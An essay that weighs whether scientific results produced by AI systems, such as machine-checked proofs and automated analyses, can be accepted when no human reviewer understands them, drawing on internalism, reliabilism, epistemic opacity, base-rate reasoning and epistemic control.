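# Human oversight of AI-generated scientific results and the requirement to understand them

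## The problem: accepting results that no reviewer can follow

Human oversight of AI-generated scientific results means that people check the proofs, analyses and papers AI systems write before other researchers rely on them. AI systems now write these faster, and at greater length, than a reviewer can read. Torres (2026), in *No. 028* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that arXiv, the server where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received about 9,900 submissions in September 2016 and about 40,400 in September 2026. Some of that growth predates today's AI, but Gault (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in the past two years. In October arXiv capped each submitter at two papers a month and still received 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).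 Individual results have also grown longer. In September the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. Claude wrote 13 million lines in eleven days. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 days to finish. OpenAI followed in October with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each took roughly three hours of ordinary computing. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, appeared in November.

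A reviewer who cannot follow a result can refuse it, take it on trust, or look for another way to check it. Which of these is reasonable depends on what acceptance requires, and to answer that we need to give a few ordinary words fixed meanings.

### The terms

A *result* is a claim put forward for others to build on, together with the work meant to support it. In 2023, for example, researchers reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. The result includes both that claim and the measurements behind it.

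*Verification* is any accepted check that a result is correct, whether or not the checker learns why it is. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) describes how the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop checked the A-Lab's result by reanalysing its data and concluded that none of the compounds was truly new. *Nature* later published a correction.

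*Justification* is what makes it reasonable to accept a claim. It may consist of reasons that a person can state, or of the reliability of the method that produced the claim. For example, one chess player moves a knight and can explain that it now attacks the king and a rook at once. Another plays whatever move the program Stockfish recommends, and can say only that Stockfish wins. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses chess engines as an example of trust based on winning rather than on understanding the moves. People disagree about whether the second player has a justification or merely a good habit.

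*Understanding why* a result holds means grasping for oneself what makes it true. For example, the sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A program can confirm this pattern for a million cases without showing anyone the cause. A person can see the cause by laying out a square of dots and noticing that the next odd number is exactly enough to add one more layer around two adjacent sides. That person can then explain the pattern, defend it against a doubter and work out a changed case. If the numbers are even instead, for instance, the dots fill a rectangle one unit longer than it is wide.

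A *reviewer*, such as a journal referee, checks a result on behalf of others and gives a verdict that helps them decide whether to accept it. *Overseer* is a broader term that also covers the laboratory head who signs off an AI system's analysis and the official who decides whether hospitals may act on it. Reviewers do not always read what they judge. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a referee who declined to look for an error in a long manuscript on magic squares, on the grounds that proofs of that kind almost always contain one. The referee advised Fukui to rewrite the argument in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Fukui did so and found a step that the manuscript had never proved. The referee's suspicion was correct, but it was based on experience with similar papers, not on an understanding of this one.

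### The argument

With the words in place, four lines are enough to state the difficulty.

1. A result may enter science only if accepting it is justified.
2. Accepting it is justified only if some individual human reviewer grasps why it holds.
3. For many AI-produced results, no individual human reviewer can grasp why they hold.
4. So those results may not enter science.

To "enter science" here means that other researchers may cite the result and build on it without doing the work again.

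The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its three premises must also accept its conclusion. No individual reviewer can grasp why a result of the kind described in premise 3 holds. Under premise 2, accepting a result is justified only if some individual reviewer grasps why it holds, so accepting this one is not justified. Under premise 1, a result may enter only if accepting it is justified, so this one stays out. Both steps use *modus tollens* (if A requires B, and B is missing, then A is missing), and neither depends on a machine having done the work. The same reasoning would bar a proof or an experiment by human beings that no one person could follow as a whole, and anyone who holds premise 2 must accept that consequence or explain why it does not follow.

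Premise 2 is the *individual requirement* that accepting a result is justified only if at least one human reviewer grasps why it holds. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a reviewer can have a firm grasp of an explanation for an effect that does not exist. A defender of the requirement will therefore want verification as well. The weaker *group requirement* allows several people to each grasp part of why the result holds, provided that together they cover the whole result.

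Premise 3 combines two complaints. The first is that some results are too hard or too long for any reviewer to follow. The second is that there are too many results to review, even if a competent person could master any one of them given enough time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), writing about research inside AI companies in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think volume is the nearer danger because it threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce anything beyond expert understanding. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, estimates that the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 in five years. This assumes that the length of task that AI agents (systems that carry out long jobs on their own) can finish keeps doubling every four to seven months, and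 that people check no faster than now. The extrapolation is shaky, since an agent that can do longer tasks does not necessarily produce proportionately more results, and machines will do some of the checking, but it is hard to doubt that the gap will grow.

The word "can" in premise 3 also needs a time limit. If it means "can within the month", the conclusion justifies excluding a result only for that month. Reading it as "can ever" makes the premise a much stronger claim, which nobody can establish by citing a proof that came out last week.

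### Four responses

Since the argument is valid, the choice is between living with the conclusion and changing a premise.

Some people accept the conclusion, at least in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, defend something close to the individual requirement. They argue that proofs have been able to justify mathematical beliefs because they are intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can in principle check one alone, without trusting anyone. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reaches a similar policy for different reasons. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification. But Tao also says that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's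 reputation or diligence. Someone with this view does not have to accept premise 2. They can instead strengthen premise 1 so that a result must be explained as well as justified to enter the literature, which would exclude some theorems that we are justified in believing.

The conclusion seems harder to accept outside mathematics. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of its mechanism, and that they still use lithium that way. A defender of the conclusion can answer that using a treatment is different from counting it as part of scientific knowledge, or that a reviewer of a clinical trial needs to understand why the trial supports the claim but doesn't need to understand the chemistry. The second answer changes the requirement, because the reviewer now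 has to understand the evidence for the result, whereas premise 2 required understanding what makes the result true.

Another response is to require reliability instead of understanding. Premise 2 would then be that accepting a result is justified only if a method of tested reliability produced or checked it. Fukui takes this position for mathematics. Once people have fixed a statement and its assumptions, the small core program of a proof checker can decide whether a submitted proof establishes that statement, and Fukui argues that peer review is no longer needed for that job. But it is hard to know that a method is reliable without already trusting it. Every game tests a chess engine because the rules determine who won, but much of science has no comparable way to score results. The A-Lab's makers advertised a success rate of 71 per cent, and the reanalysis focused on what they had counted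 as a success. Using another AI system to do the scoring may not help either, since *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) warns that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems whose papers they assess.

A third possibility is the group requirement, under which a group must understand the result but no individual has to understand all of it. Science already seems to work this way. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig was asking who, if anyone, knows the conclusion of a physics paper with a hundred authors. Bodkin and colleagues build on this idea and propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must answer without AI assistance. No one person has to be able to answer for everything, but someone must be able to answer for each key aspect. Heidari and Mohseni, who also locate understanding in a community, warn that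 group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. The group requirement also doesn't help with a result that nobody has studied, however large the group is.

Finally, one can deny premise 3 and say that people can recover the understanding, given time and help. Fukui reports that five days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as some 17 million lines of code, a rewritten version had a compact edition of about 113,000 lines. But the compact edition is still code, and Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Perhaps reviewers could come to understand any given result if they gave it a year, but they might still be unable to understand every result that arrives in that year. Tao expects a backlog at every stage, with proofs piling up faster than people can verify them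 and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. So this response addresses the difficulty of the results much better than their volume.

Some people combine these responses. Heidari and Mohseni propose that journals mark an AI-found result as *verified* when it has passed an accepted, reliable check, and as *understood* only when members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. A group may share this understanding. Researchers could use a result that is only verified, as long as they say so.

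### Three aims of oversight

The word "oversight" covers three aims, which makes the dispute harder to follow. An overseer may want to make sure that a result is correct, to have people understand it, or to control what anyone does with it, such as publishing it, funding more work like it, or treating patients based on it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) observes that arguments for keeping humans involved in automated decisions usually appeal to ethics and law. In science, the benefits are also *epistemic*, meaning that they concern what people know and how well they know it.

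A check can serve one of these aims without serving the others. Showing that a result is correct requires a procedure that would have failed if the result were wrong. A proof checker does this by comparing each step with the rules of logic, and nobody has to understand the proof for the check to succeed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the November proof one day after its release. Its signatories declared full confidence that the proof was correct and looked forward to the work that would explain its new ideas. Understanding requires a person to grasp the result, and an oral examination is a fair test of that. But a fluent researcher can pass the examination even if the argument has a hole that nobody thought to ask about. In August 2026 Anthropic ran both kinds of check on a number-theory result that Claude had found. Two of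 the company's mathematicians studied the work to understand it and relate it to earlier research, while Claude and another member of staff wrote a Lean version to test whether it was right.

Control requires authority, which a person can have without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic describes AI as leading a piece of work when the system completes most of it and a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. That description doesn't require the human to understand what the system did, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. This is too strong as a general rule, because a drug regulator can make a sensible decision from trial data without knowing how the drug works. The claim is more plausible when the approver has to predict how something will behave in untested conditions.

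Perfect correctness would not make human control unnecessary either. Heidari and Mohseni draw a comparison with elections, where announcing the winner would not replace the vote even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty. Similarly, they argue, people who are accountable to others should decide which questions matter and what a finding means for them, however good the AI system's judgement is. Someone could accept this argument and want considerable human oversight, yet still think premise 2 is false. The individual requirement concerns when it is reasonable to accept a result, and wanting to learn from the result or govern its use does not by itself support that requirement.

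## What justification asks for: reasons one can state, or a reliable method

Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies a belief, and the chess player who copies Stockfish is one case of that dispute. *Internalism* holds that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to the reasons for it and could state them. *Externalism* holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot explain how it works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) applies this distinction to machine learning. Models simple enough for a person to read fit the internalist view, while models that people can only interpret afterwards, from their behaviour, fit the externalist one.

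### A thermometer

A parent who doesn't know how a digital thermometer's sensor works reads 39.2 °C off it and concludes that a child has a fever. For an externalist, the belief is justified if the thermometer is in fact accurate. An internalist would say that justification depends on what reasons the parent could give if challenged. The parent can usually give some, such as that the thermometer matched the doctor's last winter and that the child's forehead is hot.

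Internalists and externalists disagree about more unusual cases. Suppose two parents buy new thermometers of the same make, but one is faulty and always shows 39.2. Both children happen to have a temperature of exactly 39.2. The parents have seen the same packaging and the same reading, so an internalist must say they are equally justified. An externalist will say that only the parent with the working thermometer is justified, although neither parent could tell from the reading whose thermometer works. Now suppose someone takes an excellent thermometer from a drawer and believes its reading without considering whether it works. Simple externalism counts that belief as justified too, which seems generous, since the person would have believed a broken thermometer just as readily.

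The individual requirement conflicts with externalism, but it doesn't follow from internalism either. The parent's reasons are about the thermometer, not the cause of the fever. Similarly, a reviewer who can say that a checking procedure caught 98 of the last 100 planted errors has a reason that anyone can inspect, but may not understand why the result holds. To arrive at the individual requirement, an internalist must also claim that reasons about the method don't count, or don't count for enough.

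### Epistemic opacity

Computers made the dispute more pressing, because scientists began to rely on calculations with more steps than anyone could follow. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives two definitions on which much of the later debate builds:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* relative to a cognitive agent X, at a time t, exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" in it.
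- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether the output deserves belief. Ordinary opacity depends on what a person knows. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give the example of a tiny program that prints a greeting, which is opaque to almost everyone except those who know the processor's circuits well enough to justify every step. Essential opacity remains however much training a person has. Humphreys thinks it affects most simulations, which are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice, so sharing the steps among colleagues would not help.

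Durán and Formanek distinguish two ways a process can be opaque to a person. The person may lack access to the steps, for instance because the computer discards them as it runs, or may have access to all of them but be unable to check them in the time available. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is opaque only in the second way, since anyone can open its 17 million lines. Neural networks, the webs of weighted connections behind most current AI, add a further difficulty. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, explains that researchers can inspect every weight in a network and still not know what rule the weights carry out. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from the person's limits, in which case a better-trained reviewer would not remove it.

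If believing a result requires surveying every step that led to it, nobody is justified in believing the output of an essentially opaque process. That would rule out most of what scientists learn from simulations. Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement to survey every step.

### Computational reliabilism

Their alternative starts from *process reliabilism*, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its simplest form, the theory is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, so a single success is not enough to make it reliable. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine.

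*Computational reliabilism* keeps Goldman's conditional, with a reliable computer simulation as the process and a statement about its results as the belief. On Goldman's account, the believer needs no reason to think the process reliable, like the person with the thermometer from the drawer. Durán and Formanek object that this doesn't explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their simulations. On their amended account, a researcher may believe the output without having followed the calculation, but anyone who uses a procedure to show that the simulation is reliable must have reasons for trusting that procedure. They describe four sources of reliability.

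The strongest is what engineers call verification and validation. Verification, in this narrower sense, means checking that the program correctly solves the equations of its mathematical model. Validation means comparing the output with real-world measurements to see whether the match is close enough for the intended use. A simulation can pass one and fail the other, for example if it correctly solves equations that describe the real system poorly.

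Robustness analysis compares several models. If their results agree on an outcome, researchers look for the structure the models share and treat it as the likely cause. Durán and Formanek illustrate this with a comparison of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations joined by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak agreed closely. The cruder population model predicted that a larger share of people would be infected, by 5 to 10 per cent, and the researchers could trace this to its assumption that people mix evenly. But both models started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

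The remaining sources of reliability are a technique's history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, though they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They give no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

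Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and sorts the *reliability indicators* into three types: an algorithm's technical performance, its connection with established science, and its treatment by the scientific community, which debates its outputs and tries to replicate them. Durán's example of why performance is not enough is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported accuracy of around 95 per cent. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had originally found a real pattern. Durán argues that these results still do not justify believing the network when it classifies someone as a criminal, because who counts as a criminal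 depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with what researchers know about either.

A good scientific basis is not enough either. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers using BenevolentAI, a system that draws on known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, proposed treating patients with the arthritis drug baricitinib. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, especially in immunodeficient patients. The original team largely accepted the concern, and research on the drug continued. On Durán's account, this exchange helped make the system's output trustworthy because it established the conditions under which people could use it.

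Durán contrasts this with *transparency*, which justifies an output by showing how the algorithm produced it. Inspecting the face classifier would have shown which facial measurements led to each classification, but citing those measurements to justify the classification would be circular. The missing justification had to come from outside the classifier. This is a good argument against treating transparency as sufficient, but it doesn't show that transparency is useless. One well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation of its classifications would reveal this problem, but its accuracy on similar photographs would not.

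Computational reliabilism also depends on a system's internal features more than its name suggests. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) identifies three main difficulties for the theory, one of which is that a device's internal features are indispensable. Several of Durán's own indicators, such as the choice of network architecture and the scientific models in the code, are facts about these features. The theory therefore still requires some knowledge of the system, even though it doesn't require anyone to follow the path from a given input to a given output.

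### When a good record does not carry over

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses an objection from Humphreys about "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Humphreys thinks that an error can be grave enough for us to stop calling software reliable, even if it hardly changes the software's success rate. For example, face-recognition software might nearly always identify the right suspect but once pick out an innocent person. Durán discusses the objection using the case of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software reserved for it.

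Durán replies that errors of this kind occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. A reliabilist who finds the faulty or missing indicator can therefore withdraw confidence without waiting for the success rate to fall. With Ariane 5, the missing indicator was a formal check of the old software under the new flight conditions. This explains the failure well, but it is less help to a reviewer before the launch, who has to work out which indicator is missing while everything still seems fine.

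Durán accepts that an algorithm may also be reliable in one setting and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched the judgement of local doctors. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds no single level at which to compare a doctor's reliability with a machine's. A system could be better than doctors across all patients but worse for patients over eighty, so the advice to defer to whichever is more reliable would give two answers for an eighty-five-year-old.

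Someone also has to judge the indicators. A simulation that uses random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them, the tests of that program depend on mathematics, and so on. Durán and Formanek require every link in this chain to be reliable but admit they cannot say where it ends. Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators and describes the resulting justification as provisional, comparing it to the justification for trusting a microscope. Scientists trust microscopes because of the laws of optics, trained observers and a community able to reject bad observations, although none of these is infallible.

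That seems a fair reply, and the internalist's position is not obviously stronger. A mathematician who reads a proof line by line relies on memory and attention without first showing that they are reliable. But the amendment to Goldman's theory requires people to give reasons for trusting the checks, so computational reliabilism is no longer purely externalist. It needs people who understand the method, even if nobody understands the result.

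### How much a passed test is worth

A good test can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that 60 per cent of an AI system's results are correct, and that a test passes 98 per cent of the correct results and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 results, it passes 588 of the 600 correct ones and 40 of the 400 wrong ones. The probability that a passed result is correct is therefore 588/628, or about 94 per cent.

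When the same test is applied to a system that is right only 20 per cent of the time, it passes 196 correct results and 80 wrong ones, so the probability that a passed result is correct falls to 196/276, about 71 per cent. The test is as accurate as before, but more of the results it checks are wrong. If *b* is the *base rate*, the share of results that are correct before testing, the probability is 0.98*b* / (0.98*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*)). The table also gives figures for a stricter test that passes only 1 per cent of wrong results.

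| Base rate | Passed result is correct, if the test passes 10% of wrong results | Passed result is correct, if it passes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% |

A second test can help. With a base rate of 20 per cent, passing two tests of the weaker kind would raise the probability to about 96 per cent if their errors are independent. Two AI reviewers built on the same model may well miss the same errors, in which case the second review adds little.

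For a first-of-its-kind result, it is unclear which base rate to put in the left-hand column, because the result belongs to many classes and each has its own base rate. One could have classed November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with other results from the AI system that wrote it, or with earlier claimed proofs of the hypothesis, all of which had failed. The choice matters little when a test almost never passes a wrong result, as with a proof checker, but it matters a great deal in most empirical work. The test's error rates are also uncertain there, because people measured them on results whose truth they already knew, and a new result may contain a new kind of mistake. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) similarly concludes that scientists can use generative AI reliably where they have mature knowledge to filter its outputs, and that a reliable way of working with it may be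 impossible where they lack such knowledge.

### Proposing a result and justifying it

A method's good record also supports only the kind of claim the method was tested on. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this a general argument about AI models that scientists train to predict a phenomenon and then analyse for insight into its causes. Scientists test such a model by comparing its predictions with what happens, and they test an explanation of the model by comparing it with the model. Neither test checks whether the model works the way the phenomenon does, so even perfect scores on both would not justify a claim about mechanism. Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that such scores can justify believing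 the predictions.

A reliabilist could answer that an AI system might build a track record in proposing mechanisms, if experiments confirmed enough of its proposals. But those experiments are slow, and until the record exists, a claim about mechanism needs other support.

Duede argues that scientists often use opaque systems in this way, and relies on an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they test them. The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him after he dreamed of a snake eating its tail, though the dream is not evidence for or against that structure.

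In one of Duede's two cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and its *signature*, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so there probably was a link. They then measured how strongly each input affected the predictions, narrowed the search to three quantities, and formed a conjecture. Specially constructed knots refuted the first version, so the mathematicians revised it and proved a theorem. The proof does not depend on the network, so a reader can check it without knowing how the network worked.

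In the other case, a network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks with a score of 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers then compared the forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of these quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. In Duede's view, the improved theory must be justified by its physics and its own predictions. This support is weaker than a proof, but it can be inspected in the same way.

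Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, draws a stricter rule from the same distinction: until AI systems become explainable, scientists should use opaque ones only for discovery, never for justification. Mizrahi argues that nobody can justify an output if the process behind it is hidden. This assumes internalism, the point in dispute, and a reliabilist would deny it. Duede is more cautious, but agrees that opacity becomes a problem when the outputs are themselves the findings, as with the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicts. In 2022, Duede saw no established account, beyond their past accuracy, of why such outputs are reliable.

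In both of these cases people did the justifying. AI systems now write proofs too, and sometimes the papers and the reviews. The distinction still applies, but it no longer matches the division between machines and people. It depends on whether people can check the justification independently of the system that produced it. They can check the steps of a written proof, so a machine's proof is as good as a person's with the same steps. But an AI reviewer's verdict that a paper is sound comes from an opaque process, and it justifies trust only as far as that process is reliable.

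Much empirical work falls in between. When an AI agent selects the data, writes the analysis code and reports an effect, a person could in principle read every step. If nobody does, other researchers are relying on the agent's track record, which raises the problem of base rates. Duede's answer therefore still works when someone has carried out an independent check. It gives no reason to accept a result that the same system, or a close copy of it, both proposed and checked.

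### Tracking and tracing

Knowing that a method is reliable does not settle whether scientists are still in control of it. Emanuele Ratti, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, where having a person "in the loop" achieves little if that person can neither influence the system nor understand it. Ratti proposes two conditions for *epistemic control* over an instrument, a method or a whole research project:

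- *Tracking*: what it does responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept.
- *Tracing*: at least one scientist can explain, in the terms of the field, how it arrived at its outcome.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard laboratory technique for copying stretches of DNA, meets the tracking condition if each stage conforms to biologists' current benchmarks. It meets the tracing condition if some biologist can explain how the stages led to the final reading. A network that detects cancer from a stray marking on the scan rather than from the tissue fails the tracking condition, however accurate it is.

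How much control scientists have over a model depends on what they use it for. In cancer genomics, the best-performing models use so many features that biologists cannot translate them into an account of how a tumour develops. Biologists therefore have little control over such a model when they use it to explain cancer, but they can have more when they use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its groupings with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti concludes that Humphreys was too pessimistic in thinking that opaque systems push people out of the centre of science. People still choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, for example when they decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. But a tool that is good at classifying also draws biologists towards classification and away from explanation.

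This defence of human control depends on people making those choices. When an AI system leads a project and also selects the data and the measure of success, the defence is much weaker, and a scientist who wants to regain control has to set the standards in advance or trace the work afterwards. Tracing the work takes less understanding than the individual requirement demands. A reviewer can follow an AI system from its data to its conclusion without understanding why the conclusion is true, just as a biologist can explain how a PCR test came out positive without knowing why the patient caught the virus.

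## Knowing that a result holds and understanding why it does

A biologist who has traced a PCR test from the sample to the positive reading knows that the patient has the virus, but may not know why the patient caught it. Similarly, a person can know that a scientific result holds without understanding why. Premise 2 makes acceptance depend on understanding, so we need to know what understanding involves and whether a person can have good grounds for accepting a result without it.

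### What understanding adds to knowledge

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. The fire chief tells the owner's young son that the wiring was the cause. The boy now knows what caused the fire, because a reliable person told him, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Philosophers call this way of learning *testimony*. They disagree about whether it can ever pass on understanding, but a correct answer from a reliable source is not enough for the boy to understand. Even if the chief explained that a worn wire heats up when a current runs through it, the boy would still have to work out for himself how that led to the fire.

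Understanding also comes in degrees. The boy, his mother and an electrician may all know that the wiring caused the fire, but they don't understand it equally well. The mother, who knows that old wires can overheat, understands it better than the boy does, and the electrician, who knows which circuit was overloaded, understands it better still.

The electrician can say whether the house would have burned with a working fuse, but the boy can only guess. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, describes a person who knows the height of a flagpole, the position of the sun and that light travels in straight lines, but cannot see how these determine the length of the shadow. Someone who does see it can work out that a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and a shadow of about 17 metres when the sun is at 30 degrees. Dellsén therefore holds that grasping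 an explanation includes being able to anticipate what would happen in somewhat different circumstances, and the philosopher Alison Hills holds a similar view.

Scientists often need a theory to understand why a result holds. According to de Regt's *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, they understand a phenomenon when they explain it with an *intelligible* theory, meaning one they have the skills to use fruitfully. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt proposes as a test of intelligibility that scientists should be able to recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, a person who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility in this sense depends on who is using the theory,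 so a theory may be intelligible to one generation of physicists and not to another.

Not everyone thinks these abilities separate understanding from knowledge. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that explaining, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same cognitive abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts. If so, the electrician may simply know more than the boy. But a reviewer would still ask about the fuse to find out how much either of them understood.

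### A proof checked line by line

The sum of the first few cubes is always the square of the sum of the numbers themselves. For example, 1 + 8 + 27 = 36, which is (1 + 2 + 3)². Here is a proof:

1. The claim is true for the number 1 alone, since 1³ = 1².
2. Suppose it is true for the numbers up to *n*, and write *T* for their sum, which is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The cubes so far then add up to *T*².
3. The next sum is *T* + (*n* + 1), and its square is *T*² + 2*T*(*n* + 1) + (*n* + 1)².
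4. Since 2*T* = *n*(*n* + 1), the last two terms come to *n*(*n* + 1)² + (*n* + 1)², which is (*n* + 1)³.
5. So the square grows by exactly the next cube, and the claim stays true for ever.

A reader can check each of these lines without understanding how cubes relate to squares. That reader may have to start again to work out whether the pattern also holds for odd numbers alone.

A multiplication table makes the connection clearer. The table for 1 to 3 has the rows 1, 2, 3, then 2, 4, 6, then 3, 6, 9, and its entries add up to (1 + 2 + 3) × (1 + 2 + 3). The table can be divided into a corner, which is 1, and two L-shaped borders, which are 2, 4, 2 and 3, 6, 9, 6, 3. These add up to 1, 8 and 27, the three cubes. The outer border is 3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1), and adding the numbers from 1 up to any number and back down gives that number's square, so each border adds up to a number times its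 square. A person who sees this can answer the question about odd numbers. With only odd numbers, the border for 3 is 3 × (1 + 3 + 1), and the sum in brackets is 5 instead of 9, so the border adds up to 15 instead of 27 and the pattern fails.

Both readers are justified in believing the original formula, but only the reader of the table understands why it is true. Heidari and Mohseni say that checking a proof line by line is closer to hearing the result from a reliable source than to understanding it. Their comparison is right about understanding, but it understates the checker's justification. The checker has inspected every reason, rather than taking someone's word for the result as the boy takes the fire chief's. De Toffoli and Duede value proofs partly because a mathematician can check one without relying on anyone else. This reason supports requiring that someone be able to follow the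 steps, which is weaker than requiring that someone understand why the theorem is true.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that people make mistakes when they check long proofs. A reader with a one in a thousand chance of misjudging each line would misjudge about five lines in a proof of 5,000. Someone who understands the main idea has a second way to notice an error, for instance by seeing that a faulty step would also prove the formula for odd numbers. Understanding therefore adds to the evidence, but other independent checks can too, and premise 2 is true only if understanding is the only check that counts.

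### Anaesthesia and lithium

Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s because they could see that it kept patients unconscious through operations. Modern randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, followed roughly a century later. Heidari and Mohseni's other example of a treatment that works for unclear reasons is lithium, which psychiatrists prescribe for bipolar disorder.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to lithium and 100 to a placebo. Within a year, 30 patients on lithium relapse, compared with 60 on the placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, and if lithium had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance in far fewer than one in a thousand such trials. A reviewer who follows this reasoning is justified in believing that lithium prevents relapses in patients like these, even without knowing what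 it does in the brain.

The words "patients like these" limit what the trial justifies. If the trial left out people with kidney disease, doctors cannot tell from its results whether to give such patients the same dose. But doctors do understand that the kidneys remove lithium from the blood, so it may build up to a poisonous level in a patient whose kidneys are failing. They understand less completely how lithium steadies mood, which makes it harder to work out in advance whom it will help. They could run another trial for each new group, but until they do, they can use what they understand about the drug in place of the missing evidence.

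A proof of a theorem about all whole numbers covers every one of them, so it leaves no such gap. Understanding why the theorem is true can suggest new theorems, but it does not justify the original theorem for any more cases. So the individual requirement seems easier to defend for drugs than for proofs, although De Toffoli and Duede defend it for proofs.

### Understanding before the evidence is in

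A person can also understand something without being justified in believing it. Dellsén argues that science makes progress when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world, whether or not they have enough evidence to know that the explanation is true. In 1905 Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, small particles floating in a liquid should jiggle visibly under a microscope. Botanists had already seen a movement like this, called Brownian motion, but Einstein wrote that the available information was too imprecise to tell whether it was the movement he predicted. Physicists were also still arguing about whether heat was molecular motion. In Dellsén's view, Einstein still enabled people to understand Brownian motion, because the theory was true and the movement was real.

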